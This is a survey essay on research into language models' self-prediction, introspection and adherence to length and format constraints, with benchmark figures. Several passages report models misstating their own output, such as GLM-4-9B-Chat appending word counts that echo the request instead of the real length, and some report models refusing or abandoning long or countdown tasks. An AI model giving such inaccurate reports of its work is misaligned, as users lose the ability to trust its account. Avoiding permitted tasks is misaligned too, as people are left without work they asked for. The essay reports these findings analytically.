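That conclusion seems too strong, because this measure heavily punishes overconfidence. If reasoning leads to a probability of 0.6 for action A, an immediate answer of 0.99 has a divergence of about 1.17, while an uninformative forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.02. A model could therefore improve its score by giving less extreme probabilities when asked for a forecast, even if it could not predict the result of its reasoning. Comparing the forecasts with a constant guess of 0.5 would help rule this out.

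In Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the forecast question spread the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token, more evenly over the dilemma. Copying this pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that the spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, the forecast question works partly by making the model consider the dilemma more carefully, which it could do without knowing anything about its own habits.

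Across the benchmark's tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in fifty if there were no real difference). But the other models had not been trained on the target model's past answers, which made them much easier to beat. This comparison is therefore weaker than Binder and colleagues', although it does show an advantage without special training.

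### Self-knowledge or knowledge of what assistants write

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning a way of learning about themselves that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can notice in themselves but others have to infer. If a model correctly predicts that its reply to a greeting would begin with "Hello", that doesn't show privileged access, because most other chatbots could have predicted it too.

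*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. A self-report counts as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In the paper's example, a Gemini model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low.

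Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone who reads their own temperature off a thermometer would pass this test. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance. These reports concern text that already exists, but a forecast can go wrong in the same way. A model asked how long its reply will be may give the usual length of replies to such a request.

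*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports a closer test. The researchers gave 21 open-weight models the start of a text and two possible next words, w₁ and w₂. They measured each model's direct preference as log P(w₁) − log P(w₂), using the probabilities it assigned to the words. They also asked each model which word was better and measured its stated preference from the probabilities of the two answers. If models have privileged access to their own preferences, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage, and an experiment on grammar gave the same result.

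This suggests another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result. Llama and GPT-4o were originally trained differently, and teaching GPT-4o a sample of Llama's answers doesn't remove all the differences. A model may predict itself best just because no other model is as similar to it. But a typical prompt in the experiment by Song, Mahowald and Hu asked which word was "a better continuation". A model could sensibly treat this as a question about language without trying to predict its own next word, so a null result counts only partly against self-prediction.

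Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes between self-modelling and introspection. Self-modelling is the ability to answer questions like "If I were given this prompt, what would I write?" Introspection is access to a current internal state. For a report to count as introspection, it must be accurate, it must depend on the state, that dependence must not run through text the model has already written, and the model must internally represent being in that state. On this view, models predict themselves better than others predict them because they can use their own learned abstractions, but the experiments don't show that they examine their own processing.

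The simplest form of self-modelling would be self-simulation, in which a model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence that a model's predictions about its answers are linked to the answers in this way. They trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its replies to 500 prompts. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training included no such questions. The test limited its answers to the 50 labels, which made the task easier.

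Self-simulation would also explain why models do better on short answers than on long ones. A model can perhaps work out "Honduras" internally and find its second letter, but it can't work out a 400-word story this way before writing the first token of its forecast. It would have to rely on a rough sense of what such stories are like, which other models also have.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access but argue that this is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. Every task a model does uses its hidden states, including tasks that nobody thinks require the model to inspect itself, such as classifying the mood of a review. They also reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well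 as the models. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label after a change that removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text.

The strongest evidence that models have access to their internal states comes from Lindsey's experiments. He added a pattern for some concept to a Claude model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models that had seemed to detect internal changes often reported a change in these trials too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude because they have no access to its hidden states.

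In another experiment, Lindsey studied intended words more directly by giving Claude an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as its own reply and then asking whether it had meant to write it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the hidden states from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer seems to depend partly on what its earlier state had prepared it to write. But Claude answered after the word had appeared, and recognising an unintended word doesn't mean that it could have named the intended one in advance.

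The source of a forecast matters to someone relying on it mainly when the model is unusual. Knowledge of typical assistants is good enough to predict a model that behaves like one, but only some form of self-modelling could help predict habits peculiar to a particular model.

### Forecasts of length and cost

Estimates of length have a practical use. Merzouk and colleagues mention 2023 work in which Zheng and colleagues had a model state the expected length of each response and used these estimates to group requests for processing. More recent work concerns agents, whose users want to know a task's cost in advance.

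In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked coding agents to estimate how many tokens they would use to fix software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in open-source projects. The agents could explore the code before giving an estimate. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and all the models systematically underestimated their use.

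Most of these tokens are repeated input rather than text the agent writes, because the agent processes the whole conversation again at each step. The agents were better at estimating their output tokens. Chance also limits any such forecast. Among four runs on the same problem, the longest used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and up to thirty times as many in extreme cases. This variation may also explain part of the underestimation, since an estimate based on a typical run will be too low for the few that use far more tokens.

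*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models' estimates with those of a statistical predictor, also called TokenCast, trained on records of earlier runs. It tests estimates for whole tasks and for single calls, each of which produces one response within a task. The table gives the average error in tokens, first for the model's own estimate and then for the predictor's.

| Model and tasks | Before a response | During the response | Before the whole task |
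|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 71 / 65 | 80 / 39 | 152,000 / 144,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, coding | 106 / 87 | 109 / 82 | 221,000 / 192,000 |
| GPT-5.4, search questions | 40 / 35 | 40 / 31 | 36,900 / 34,200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, search questions | 76 / 57 | 83 / 57 | 51,000 / 39,000 |

GPT-5.4's own estimate before a coding task was almost as good as the trained predictor's, and better than those of three other methods adapted from earlier work. TokenCast did worse than the best of the four other methods in 15 of 24 pre-task comparisons across six models and four sets of tasks. Much of the difficulty of estimating before a task therefore seems to come from the task itself rather than from a special lack of self-knowledge.

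The figures for a single response are less favourable to the models. In these four cases, seeing part of the response didn't improve the models' own estimates of its length, but it cut the trained predictor's error for GPT-5.4's coding responses by 40%. The models' errors rose slightly, which probably means little because the averages before and during a response may weight long responses differently. Still, a model that has seen the first half of a response ought to estimate its total length more accurately.

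The models' errors were 6% to 18% smaller than those of a program that always guessed the median of past runs, averaged over the three moments in the table and a fourth, after each completed response. The models were also overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the ranges the models gave before starting contained the true total only 52.7% of the time, while TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time.

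Some of the error may arise because models poorly estimate how much text 200 tokens is, not because they poorly predict what they will write. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) isolates this problem by asking models how long their finished summaries are, so errors can't come from uncertainty about future text.

### Why a promise can be more reliable than a forecast

In all these tests, the model has to predict an answer that its prediction can't influence. A promise at the start of a reply can come true because it affects what the model writes next.

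The invented figures for the three-point promise illustrate the difference. Without an announcement, 40% of the replies had three numbered points. Suppose 35% had four and 25% had two. The best forecast is then "three", which is right 40% of the time. But when the model began by promising three points, 95% of the replies had three.

More generally, let a(x) be the probability that the model states the property x, and let P₀(x) be the probability that its answer has this property when nothing is stated. If the forecast and the answer come from separate runs, then for a given question

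forecast accuracy = Σ a(x) P₀(x),

which can never be higher than the largest P₀(x). For a promise, the probability that matters is the one after the statement:

keeping rate = Σ a(x) P(x | x stated).

The variation between runs that Merzouk and colleagues measured limits how well a model can predict its output, but it doesn't put the same limit on how well the model can keep a promise. Promising a length, for example, could reduce that variation if the model can use the number it has written as a guide. Poor self-prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model will break its promises.

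A model that predicts its own writing well may still fail to keep commitments about it. It may correctly forecast that it would write 300 words because that is its usual length for such a question. If it then promises 120, it needs to be able to control its length, not just know what it usually is. In Armstrong's experiments, an earlier statement sometimes made a model less likely to write something consistent with it, in which case a promise would be less reliable than a forecast.

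How much a promise can help depends on what it is about. A model that promises three points can keep its promise by writing three points, but saying that a repair will take two steps doesn't make the fault any simpler. The model can't keep that kind of promise much more often than it could correctly forecast the number of steps, unless it stops after two steps and leaves the fault in place.

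## Keeping to a stated length

To keep a promise to write 120 words, a model needs to track how many words it has written, estimate how much it still has to say, and stop in the right place. Researchers have studied this with constraints imposed on the model, not with lengths it announces without being asked.

### Counting, planning ahead and stopping

Counting words is hard for a language model because it writes tokens, and the number of tokens in a word varies. A common word is usually one token, a rare name may take four, and a comma is a token but not a word. The standard design doesn't include software to count the words, though a few lines would be enough, so the model has to infer the number from the text so far. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) traces the difficulty to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier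 tokens. Attention has no accumulator that goes up by one with each word. Probes can read a rough estimate of the remaining length from a model's hidden states, but an estimate that is off by a fifth doesn't help much when the model has promised exactly 120 words.

Counting words perfectly wouldn't be enough for a model to keep to a stated length. If a model asked for 120 words uses 80 on the first of three points, it can't go back and shorten that point, so it has to fit the other two into 40. If it has made all three points by word 90, it has to add something. To avoid both problems, it has to estimate early on how many words its later points will take, before deciding how to phrase them.

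The model then has to finish its last sentence near word 120 and stop there, because the end token normally becomes likely only when a sentence is complete. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) looked at 253 descriptions that had exceeded a range of 30 to 40 words, all from a model fine-tuned for the task. In 233 of them (92.1%), a sentence had ended inside the range and the model had kept writing. Stopping earlier might have broken other requirements in some of these cases, since the prompts also called for certain vocabulary and a certain number of sentences.

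### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements, although the models it tested are now old. It combined each of 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese) and three kinds of requirement: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". It tested 26 models on the resulting 10,800 items.

If T is the target and L is the length of the reply, the deviation is

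d = (L − T) / T.

For "equal to" items, the score is

100 · e^(5d) if d is negative, and 100 · e^(−2d) otherwise.

For a target of 120 words, this gives:

| Words written | Deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | −20% | 37 |
| 108 | −10% | 61 |
| 120 | 0% | 100 |
| 132 | +10% | 82 |
| 144 | +20% | 67 |

Replies that are too short lose more than replies that are too long because, the researchers argue, a reader can delete extra text but can't supply what is missing. That makes sense for a draft that someone will edit, but less sense for a form that rejects anything over the limit. If a model promises exactly 120 words, it breaks the promise whether it writes too many or too few.

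On "equal to" items, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, which is what a model would score if it always wrote 10% too little or 26% too much. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes reasoning text before answering, scored highest at 75.4. The rankings depend partly on the formula. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, missed its targets by 23% on average and scored 48.7, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning missed by 33% and scored 61.3. This can happen because the formula penalizes shortfalls more than overruns, and one very large overrun raises the average deviation much more than it lowers the average score.

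"At most" items were far easier, and 19 models scored above 90 on them. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on "at most" and 49.1 on "equal to". A model can keep to an upper limit without counting by writing much less than the limit. A 60-word reply meets "at most 120 words", but it would score only 8 as an attempt at exactly 120.

The scores also fell as the targets grew. Up to 128 words, o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, Gemini's score dropped from 81 to 37, and at 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. Part of the drop came from models avoiding the task rather than miscounting. When the target was 8,192 words, they did this in more than a tenth of replies on average, for example by refusing or by breaking off early.

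Input length also mattered. When the researchers cut the same source texts to three lengths and had the models continue them, 21 of the 26 models scored markedly lower on longer inputs. If long conversations have the same effect, a model will keep to a promised length less reliably late in a session than at the start.

A model can use its reasoning text to count words. In the cases that the researchers read closely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a reply in its reasoning, counted the words and rewrote the draft if the number was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets and failed with long ones. The paper's table only partly supports its conclusion that reasoning models follow lengths best. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 47.7, lower than the 54.3 scored by its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did slightly worse with reasoning than without.

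### Misjudging finished text

A model that could count its words while writing should also be able to report how many it has written. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having each model add a word count at the end of its reply. In the examples they present, models that exceeded a short target reported too few words, and models that fell short of a long one reported too many. Both errors move the reported count towards the number requested.

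The clearest case was GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, whose reported counts matched the instruction even when its replies did not. The researchers suggest that it reported the count as if it had complied, without measuring its reply. It's also possible that a model with only a rough estimate of the length repeats the one relevant number in its input. In either case, "(120 words)" at the end of a reply is poor evidence that the reply has 120 words.

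*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* tested counting more directly. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters summarised US government reports at lengths between 100 and 400 tokens, then estimated the length of their own summaries. All three models' estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, whether the unit was tokens, words or sentences. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at counting words than tokens, and also better at hitting word targets than token targets. This is consistent with poor counting causing poor length control, but a correlation across three small models can't establish that.

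Training experiments give a better test. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with LIFEBench's, rewarded small models for getting close to a target length and also trained them to count the words in their own outputs, including outputs that had missed the target. On LIFEBench targets under 4,000 words, the combined training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.8 to 80.6 and cut its average deviation from 31% to 11%. The length reward alone raised the score to 70.9.

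Training on counting alone barely changed the models' scores. Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7. But models trained on counting first and then with the length reward scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. So learning to measure the length of a finished text doesn't by itself let a model control the length of what it writes next, though it seems to make that control easier to learn. With an average deviation of 11%, the trained model would still miss a 120-word target by about 13 words.

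### Putting the count into the text

If a model can't keep an accurate count internally, the count can be put in the text for it to read. In the second part of *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, software paused the model after each sentence, counted the words so far and inserted the number into the text. The prompt explained what these numbers meant, and the models needed no extra training.

The targets ran from 100 to 400 words. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-8B came within ten words of the target in 6% of its government summaries. With the counter, that share rose to 48%, and the average error fell from 61 words to 21. Another model's ratings of the summaries' quality hardly changed. On short biographies, which Qwen3-8B wrote from memory, the share within ten words rose from 9% to 74%.

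These gains show that the missing count was a large part of the problem, but more than half of the summaries still missed by over ten words. One likely reason is that the model sees the count only at the end of each sentence. If it sees "105" with a target of 120, it has to write a final sentence of about 15 words without a running count. The count also doesn't help the model decide what to say. On general questions, models sometimes made their answers worse to reach the target, and the researchers used further training to correct this.

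Xie and Lee added instructions to the prompt that made the model number every word as it wrote, counting down from the target without an outside counter. A four-word reply would look like "(4) Cats (3) sleep (2) all (1) day (0)", though with a different style of bracket. The model must stop after zero, and software then removes the numbers.

The countdown works because it replaces one long calculation with many trivial ones. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so without the countdown, it would have to do the whole count within that amount to work out that it had just written its 437th word. With the countdown, it only has to read the last number and subtract one. The countdown also shows how many words remain and gives the model a clear place to stop, at zero. It does not help the model judge how much it has to say. A model that runs out of material with 30 words left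 may fill the rest with bare numbers, and Xie and Lee had to add a rule against ending with dozens of them.

They first asked for coherent text on any subject, with targets from 1 to 1,000 words, and counted only exact matches:

| Model | Plain instruction | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
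| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The last row shows OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model. With a plain instruction, it already produced exactly the requested length in 41.6% of cases and missed by only 4% on average. With the countdown, it was exact somewhat more often, but its average deviation rose to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown looked like an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

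They also tested varied user requests with target lengths. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from under 30% to above 95%, with no loss of quality. But one passage gives the countdown result as 96.3%, while another gives 74.9% and says that the quality rating fell by almost a full point. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, the quality rating rose from 4.06 to 5.33, with 66.9% exact matches. The countdown clearly helps a great deal, since several other models improved by similar amounts, but the size of the gain on realistic requests and the effect on quality are uncertain.

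A numbered reply is also unpleasant to read and takes at least twice as many tokens. A model that reasons before replying could do the numbering in its reasoning and then copy out the reply without the numbers, which may partly explain how such models already meet short length targets.

### Where models stood in late 2026

More recent models still miss exact word counts, even very small ones. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked short questions and told models to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 62.7% with its reasoning turned off. The average error across all answers was only 0.7 words, so the low rates partly reflect a standard that counts being one word off as a failure.

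When the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time, compared with an average of about 47% when the same six had to match an exact count.

The wording of the requirement mattered almost as much. Across nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the correct length 54.9% of the time. Moving the number to the end, as in "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", reduced this to 36.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 80.7% to 35.7%. A model that understood the requirement and counted its words shouldn't be so sensitive to phrasing.

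For long texts, errors remain large. *StoryScope* (2026) had five models write more than 10,000 stories each, requesting "approximately" a given number of words, with a median target of 5,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the target in 38.4% of its stories, Gemini 3 Flash in 19.4% and GPT-5.4 in 9.6%. GPT-5.4's typical story missed its target by about 40%. Its average length of 6,651 words was still close to the average target of 6,242, because it wrote too much for some targets and too little for others.

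*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports smaller errors. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash missed the requested length of a passage by 7% to 12% on average. But the software it tested made the model try again when the length was wrong, and passages took about two attempts on average, so errors would probably be larger with a single attempt.

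In the November 2026 study of contested questions by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, all eight models averaged fewer words than the upper limit they were given, at every limit from 50 to 1,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, averaging 49 words under a limit of 50, and Grok 4 was furthest below, averaging 280 under a limit of 1,000. The study presents these figures as ratios of actual length to the limit. Grok's ratio of 0.28 is low, but a reply shorter than an upper limit still keeps to it. The averages don't rule out individual breaches, because some of Claude's replies could easily have had 52 words even with an average of 49.

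Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, found many breaches of a longer limit. They had 20 models write military planning briefs from packets of ten to twelve documents. The prompt said that a brief must not exceed 3,000 words and that anything beyond this would be discarded before grading. Even so, 289 of 660 briefs ran over, and 13 of the 20 models exceeded the limit at least once. These are the results for eight of the models:

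| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 2,392 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 3,034 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 2,811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

Claude Fable 5.1's average is below the limit only because a content filter cut off nine of its briefs, some of them after very few words. More capable models weren't reliably better at keeping to the limit. Claude Opus 5 broke it in nine cases out of ten, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Extra reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which exceeded the limit in every brief at low, medium and high effort.

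The models that always kept the 3,000-word limit stayed well below it. GPT-6 Astra's longest brief under the limit had 2,504 words. Its briefs averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it was clearly responding to the instruction. If the instruction had been to write exactly 3,000 words, a brief of its average length under the limit would have scored 33 on LIFEBench's formula. GPT-5.4 also kept a limit more reliably than it hit a target. It kept the 3,000-word limit in all 30 of its briefs, but in another study it came within 10% of the target length in fewer than a tenth of its stories.

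One likely reason that models kept the limits in one study and broke them in the other is that the planning prompt required more content. It listed twelve sections to cover and included instructions to be thorough, to name units, dates and figures, and to cite a document for each determination. The essay prompt had no such list. A limit of 3,000 words is also harder to track than one of 50. The two studies used mostly different models, so it isn't possible to separate these explanations. The amount of cutting doesn't explain the difference, because Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's models had to drop at least 70% of their usual length to fit into 50 words, which is more than GPT-6 Astra had to drop for its briefs.

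Some of the errors look like stable tendencies of particular models. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), seven models wrote research reports with a target of 1,200 words. MiniMax and GLM tended to exceed it, and Gemma tended to fall short. Models with the same names erred in the same directions on the planning briefs, where MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 exceeded the limit in more than two thirds of cases and Gemma 4 31B averaged only 1,663 words. Someone who knows a model's tendency can therefore predict whether it will write too much or too little, even if the model can't.

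### Lengths that a model announces itself

In all of these tests, the researchers set the target length, mostly without regard to how long the model would have written anyway. A model that announces its own length can choose the number. If it announces its usual length for that kind of question, it will often be right even if the announcement has no influence on the reply. A high success rate would therefore show little about control without a comparison to replies written with no announcement.

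A model can also choose what kind of limit to promise. If it promises "exactly 120 words", it can miss by writing too many or too few, but it can keep a promise of "under 200 words" by stopping early. The results for ranges and upper limits suggest that models will keep the looser promise much more reliably, at least in short replies that don't have to include a long list of things.

The measured rates may not apply when a model states a length itself, as in "I'll answer in 120 words" at the top of a reply. This differs from a user's instruction, and Zhan and colleagues found large changes from much smaller differences in wording.

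A stated length is most reliable when the model has already drafted the reply in its reasoning text, because the number can then describe existing words. The model or a tool must still count them accurately. When a user asks for 120 words and the reply begins "Here is a 120-word summary", the model may have copied the number from the request, much as GLM-4-9B-Chat's reported counts matched its instructions.

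## Keeping promises about structure, wording and content

A promise to avoid "however" applies at every token of a reply, while a promise to end with "That is all" comes due only once. If the chance of a slip at each token is p, and one slip doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of writing n tokens without a slip is

keeping rate = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of breaking a promise at each token, it keeps the promise through a 500-token reply only 61% of the time. To keep it in 99% of such replies, the model could slip no more than about once in 50,000 tokens. If a model writes a promised closing phrase correctly 90% of the time, a longer reply doesn't lower that figure, at least in this simple calculation, because the phrase has only one chance to go wrong.

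In the most direct experiment, terminal constraints failed more often than avoidance constraints in long replies, the opposite of what the argument above implies. One reason is that p varies enormously from token to token. "However" is a plausible next word at the start of some sentences and almost nowhere else, so a 500-token reply may contain only a handful of places where the model could slip, and it could usually write "but" there instead. Many replies wouldn't have contained the word anyway. By contrast, the model would almost never write a required closing phrase unprompted, and it has to detect the right point to add it.

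Both kinds of constraint can influence the text only through the few tokens that state them, and those tokens compete with more and more other text as the reply grows. Nearly all the experiments on how well models keep following constraints over a long reply test constraints that a user, an operator or an experimenter imposed.

### When a second task follows

*Did You Forget What I Asked?*, mentioned earlier for its design, took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 kinds of constraint, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas, using an exact number of bullet points and ending with a given phrase. A typical prompt asks for an essay or a song that meets one constraint. The experiment then appended another task. Across more than 8,000 prompts, software checked whether the responses met their constraints:

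| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's summary gives the drop as 2 to 21 points, but the drops in its table range from 1.1 to 19.5. Several of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

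The kinds of constraint differed much more than the averages did. With one maths problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall at all, and compliance with the ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. The paper's explanation is that a model can enforce a ban at every token, but has to produce a closing phrase hundreds of tokens after the instruction. Each kind had only six prompts, however, so DeepSeek's 50-point drop amounts to about three prompts.

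The way the experiment added tasks also made instructions about closing phrases harder to pass. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great and told the model to finish the song with "Peace!" and add no words after it. The prompt then asked for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended its rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below, which counted as a failure. Many readers would say the model had followed the instruction, but it could have passed only by putting the summary first.

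A manual review of 187 failures suggests that this problem was widespread. Judging by the paper's descriptions, 169 of them fell into categories where the model followed the constraint in one part of its response but not in another. Some were plain mistakes, as when DeepSeek obeyed "Do not use commas in your response" while rewriting a sentence, then used two commas in the arithmetic that followed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models tend to apply a constraint only to the task it came with, and weaker evidence that they forget it as the text gets longer. A model might likewise break a promise made at the top of a reply when it turns to a second question.

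The paper also reports that a reminder restores compliance to between 90% and 100%. But the prompts with the reminder left out the original essay or song and kept only the constraint and the added task. With one maths problem, the responses averaged 317 tokens instead of 624, and there was no boundary between two tasks at which the constraint could lapse. In a separate part of the experiment, where the prompts differed only in whether they included the reminder, it raised compliance by just 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and in some conditions compliance fell.

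A third claim, that constraints harm the work, rests on a fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27%. The 93% is for single problems without a constraint, and the 27% is for three problems at once with a constraint, so the extra problems may account for much of the fall. But accuracy was higher with five problems, at 54%, which is hard to explain if the number of problems was the cause. The experiment also limited o4-mini to 2,048 output tokens, and OpenAI's limit includes the reasoning text, so some responses may have run out of tokens. A fairer estimate of the harm comes from single problems, where accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points across the three models when the prompt included a constraint.

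### Several constraints at once

If four constraints each hold in 90% of replies and fail independently, all four hold in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of replies. The same experiment tested combined constraints by asking for a short paragraph under one, two, three or five constraints, with up to three maths problems attached. With no maths, o4-mini met a single constraint every time and all five in 55% of cases. With three problems, it met all five in 33% of cases. Llama met all five in 95% of cases with no maths and 75% with three problems.

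Multiplying the separate rates predicts these results quite well. Each prediction below is the model's average pass rate over the 11 kinds of constraint in this part of the experiment, raised to the fifth power.

| Model | Predicted to meet all five | Met all five |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |

This check is rough because the pass rates come from the same set of responses, but it suggests that five constraints are hard to meet together mostly because there are five chances to fail, with some extra interference in Llama's case.

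One pair that the paper tested separately, a word count and an exact number of bullet points, resembles the three-point promise. All three models met this pair 15 to 22 percentage points less often than the average pair. The paper attributes the gap to interference between the two constraints. But o4-mini met both about 71% of the time, close to the 72% predicted from its separate pass rates. Llama's result looks more like interference, since it met both about 80% of the time against a predicted 93%.

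Endings were no longer the weak point in this part of the experiment, though the constraints did not include the strict closing phrase. Models did worst when they had to highlight an exact number of sections, which o4-mini did correctly 77% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. DeepSeek and Llama nearly always added a required postscript, but o4-mini did so only 78% of the time. Every model obeyed bans on words and commas in 99% to 100% of cases, so the only part of the original finding that held under the new design was that models follow avoidance constraints well.

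### Lists and outlines

One of the most common promises that models make is an exact count, such as "Here are five reasons". In one experiment, a prompt asked o4-mini for exactly three names for a black and white dog, as bullet points. The model gave Oreo, Panda and Domino, then used four more bullets to work through a maths problem about balloons, so the software counted seven bullets. Anyone scoring "five reasons" must also decide which items belong to the list.

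If a model has promised five reasons, numbering them makes it easier to keep count, because the last number it wrote shows how far it has got. The countdown that Xie and Lee used for words works in much the same way. In continuous prose, the model has to infer the count from the text, so it can more easily stop after four. But a model that numbers its reasons and runs out of ideas can still reach five by splitting one reason in two or repeating an earlier one. It has then hardly kept its promise, because it has given fewer than five distinct reasons.

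An outline should help in a similar way, because its headings stay in the model's input and show which section comes next. But a heading specifies only the topic, so a reply can include every section in the outline and still leave out the argument that the reader expected in one of them.

Models may follow a user's outline more closely than their own, because training rewards them for following instructions from users and operators. But a model's own outline may be easier for it to follow, since, as with lengths, it can announce one that suits what it was going to write anyway. A fair comparison would use identical outlines and vary only whether the user requested them or the model's reply opened with them, as Wang and Koch did with positions on moral dilemmas.

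### Drift over a conversation

A standing rule applies to every reply in a conversation. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four sessions of reflection on their careers. Its system prompt included an instruction to keep replies to one or two sentences, and the agent did so in 72% of its 6,935 replies. The share was 82% early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

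The rule seems to lose its effect as a session goes on, but other causes also contribute. Only the longer sessions have a fifteenth turn. Compliance was also worst in the session where the agent had to get three concrete steps from the user, with four details each, which is a lot to request in two sentences. Most misses were small, since 92% of replies had three sentences or fewer. The agent produced its scripted ending in 98% of sessions, so a rule about how a session ends can hold well in a real product.

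An earlier version of the prompt, used with a different group of participants, provides a rough baseline. Only the later version included an instruction to ask gently challenging questions, but it had practically no effect: the agent challenged people in 1.1% of its turns under the earlier prompt and 1.2% under the later one. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed rules only when someone could check them from the text. But the agent also broke some checkable rules. The earlier prompt told it to ask one question at a time, yet it asked several at once in 39% of its turns, compared with 42% under the later prompt, which had no such rule.

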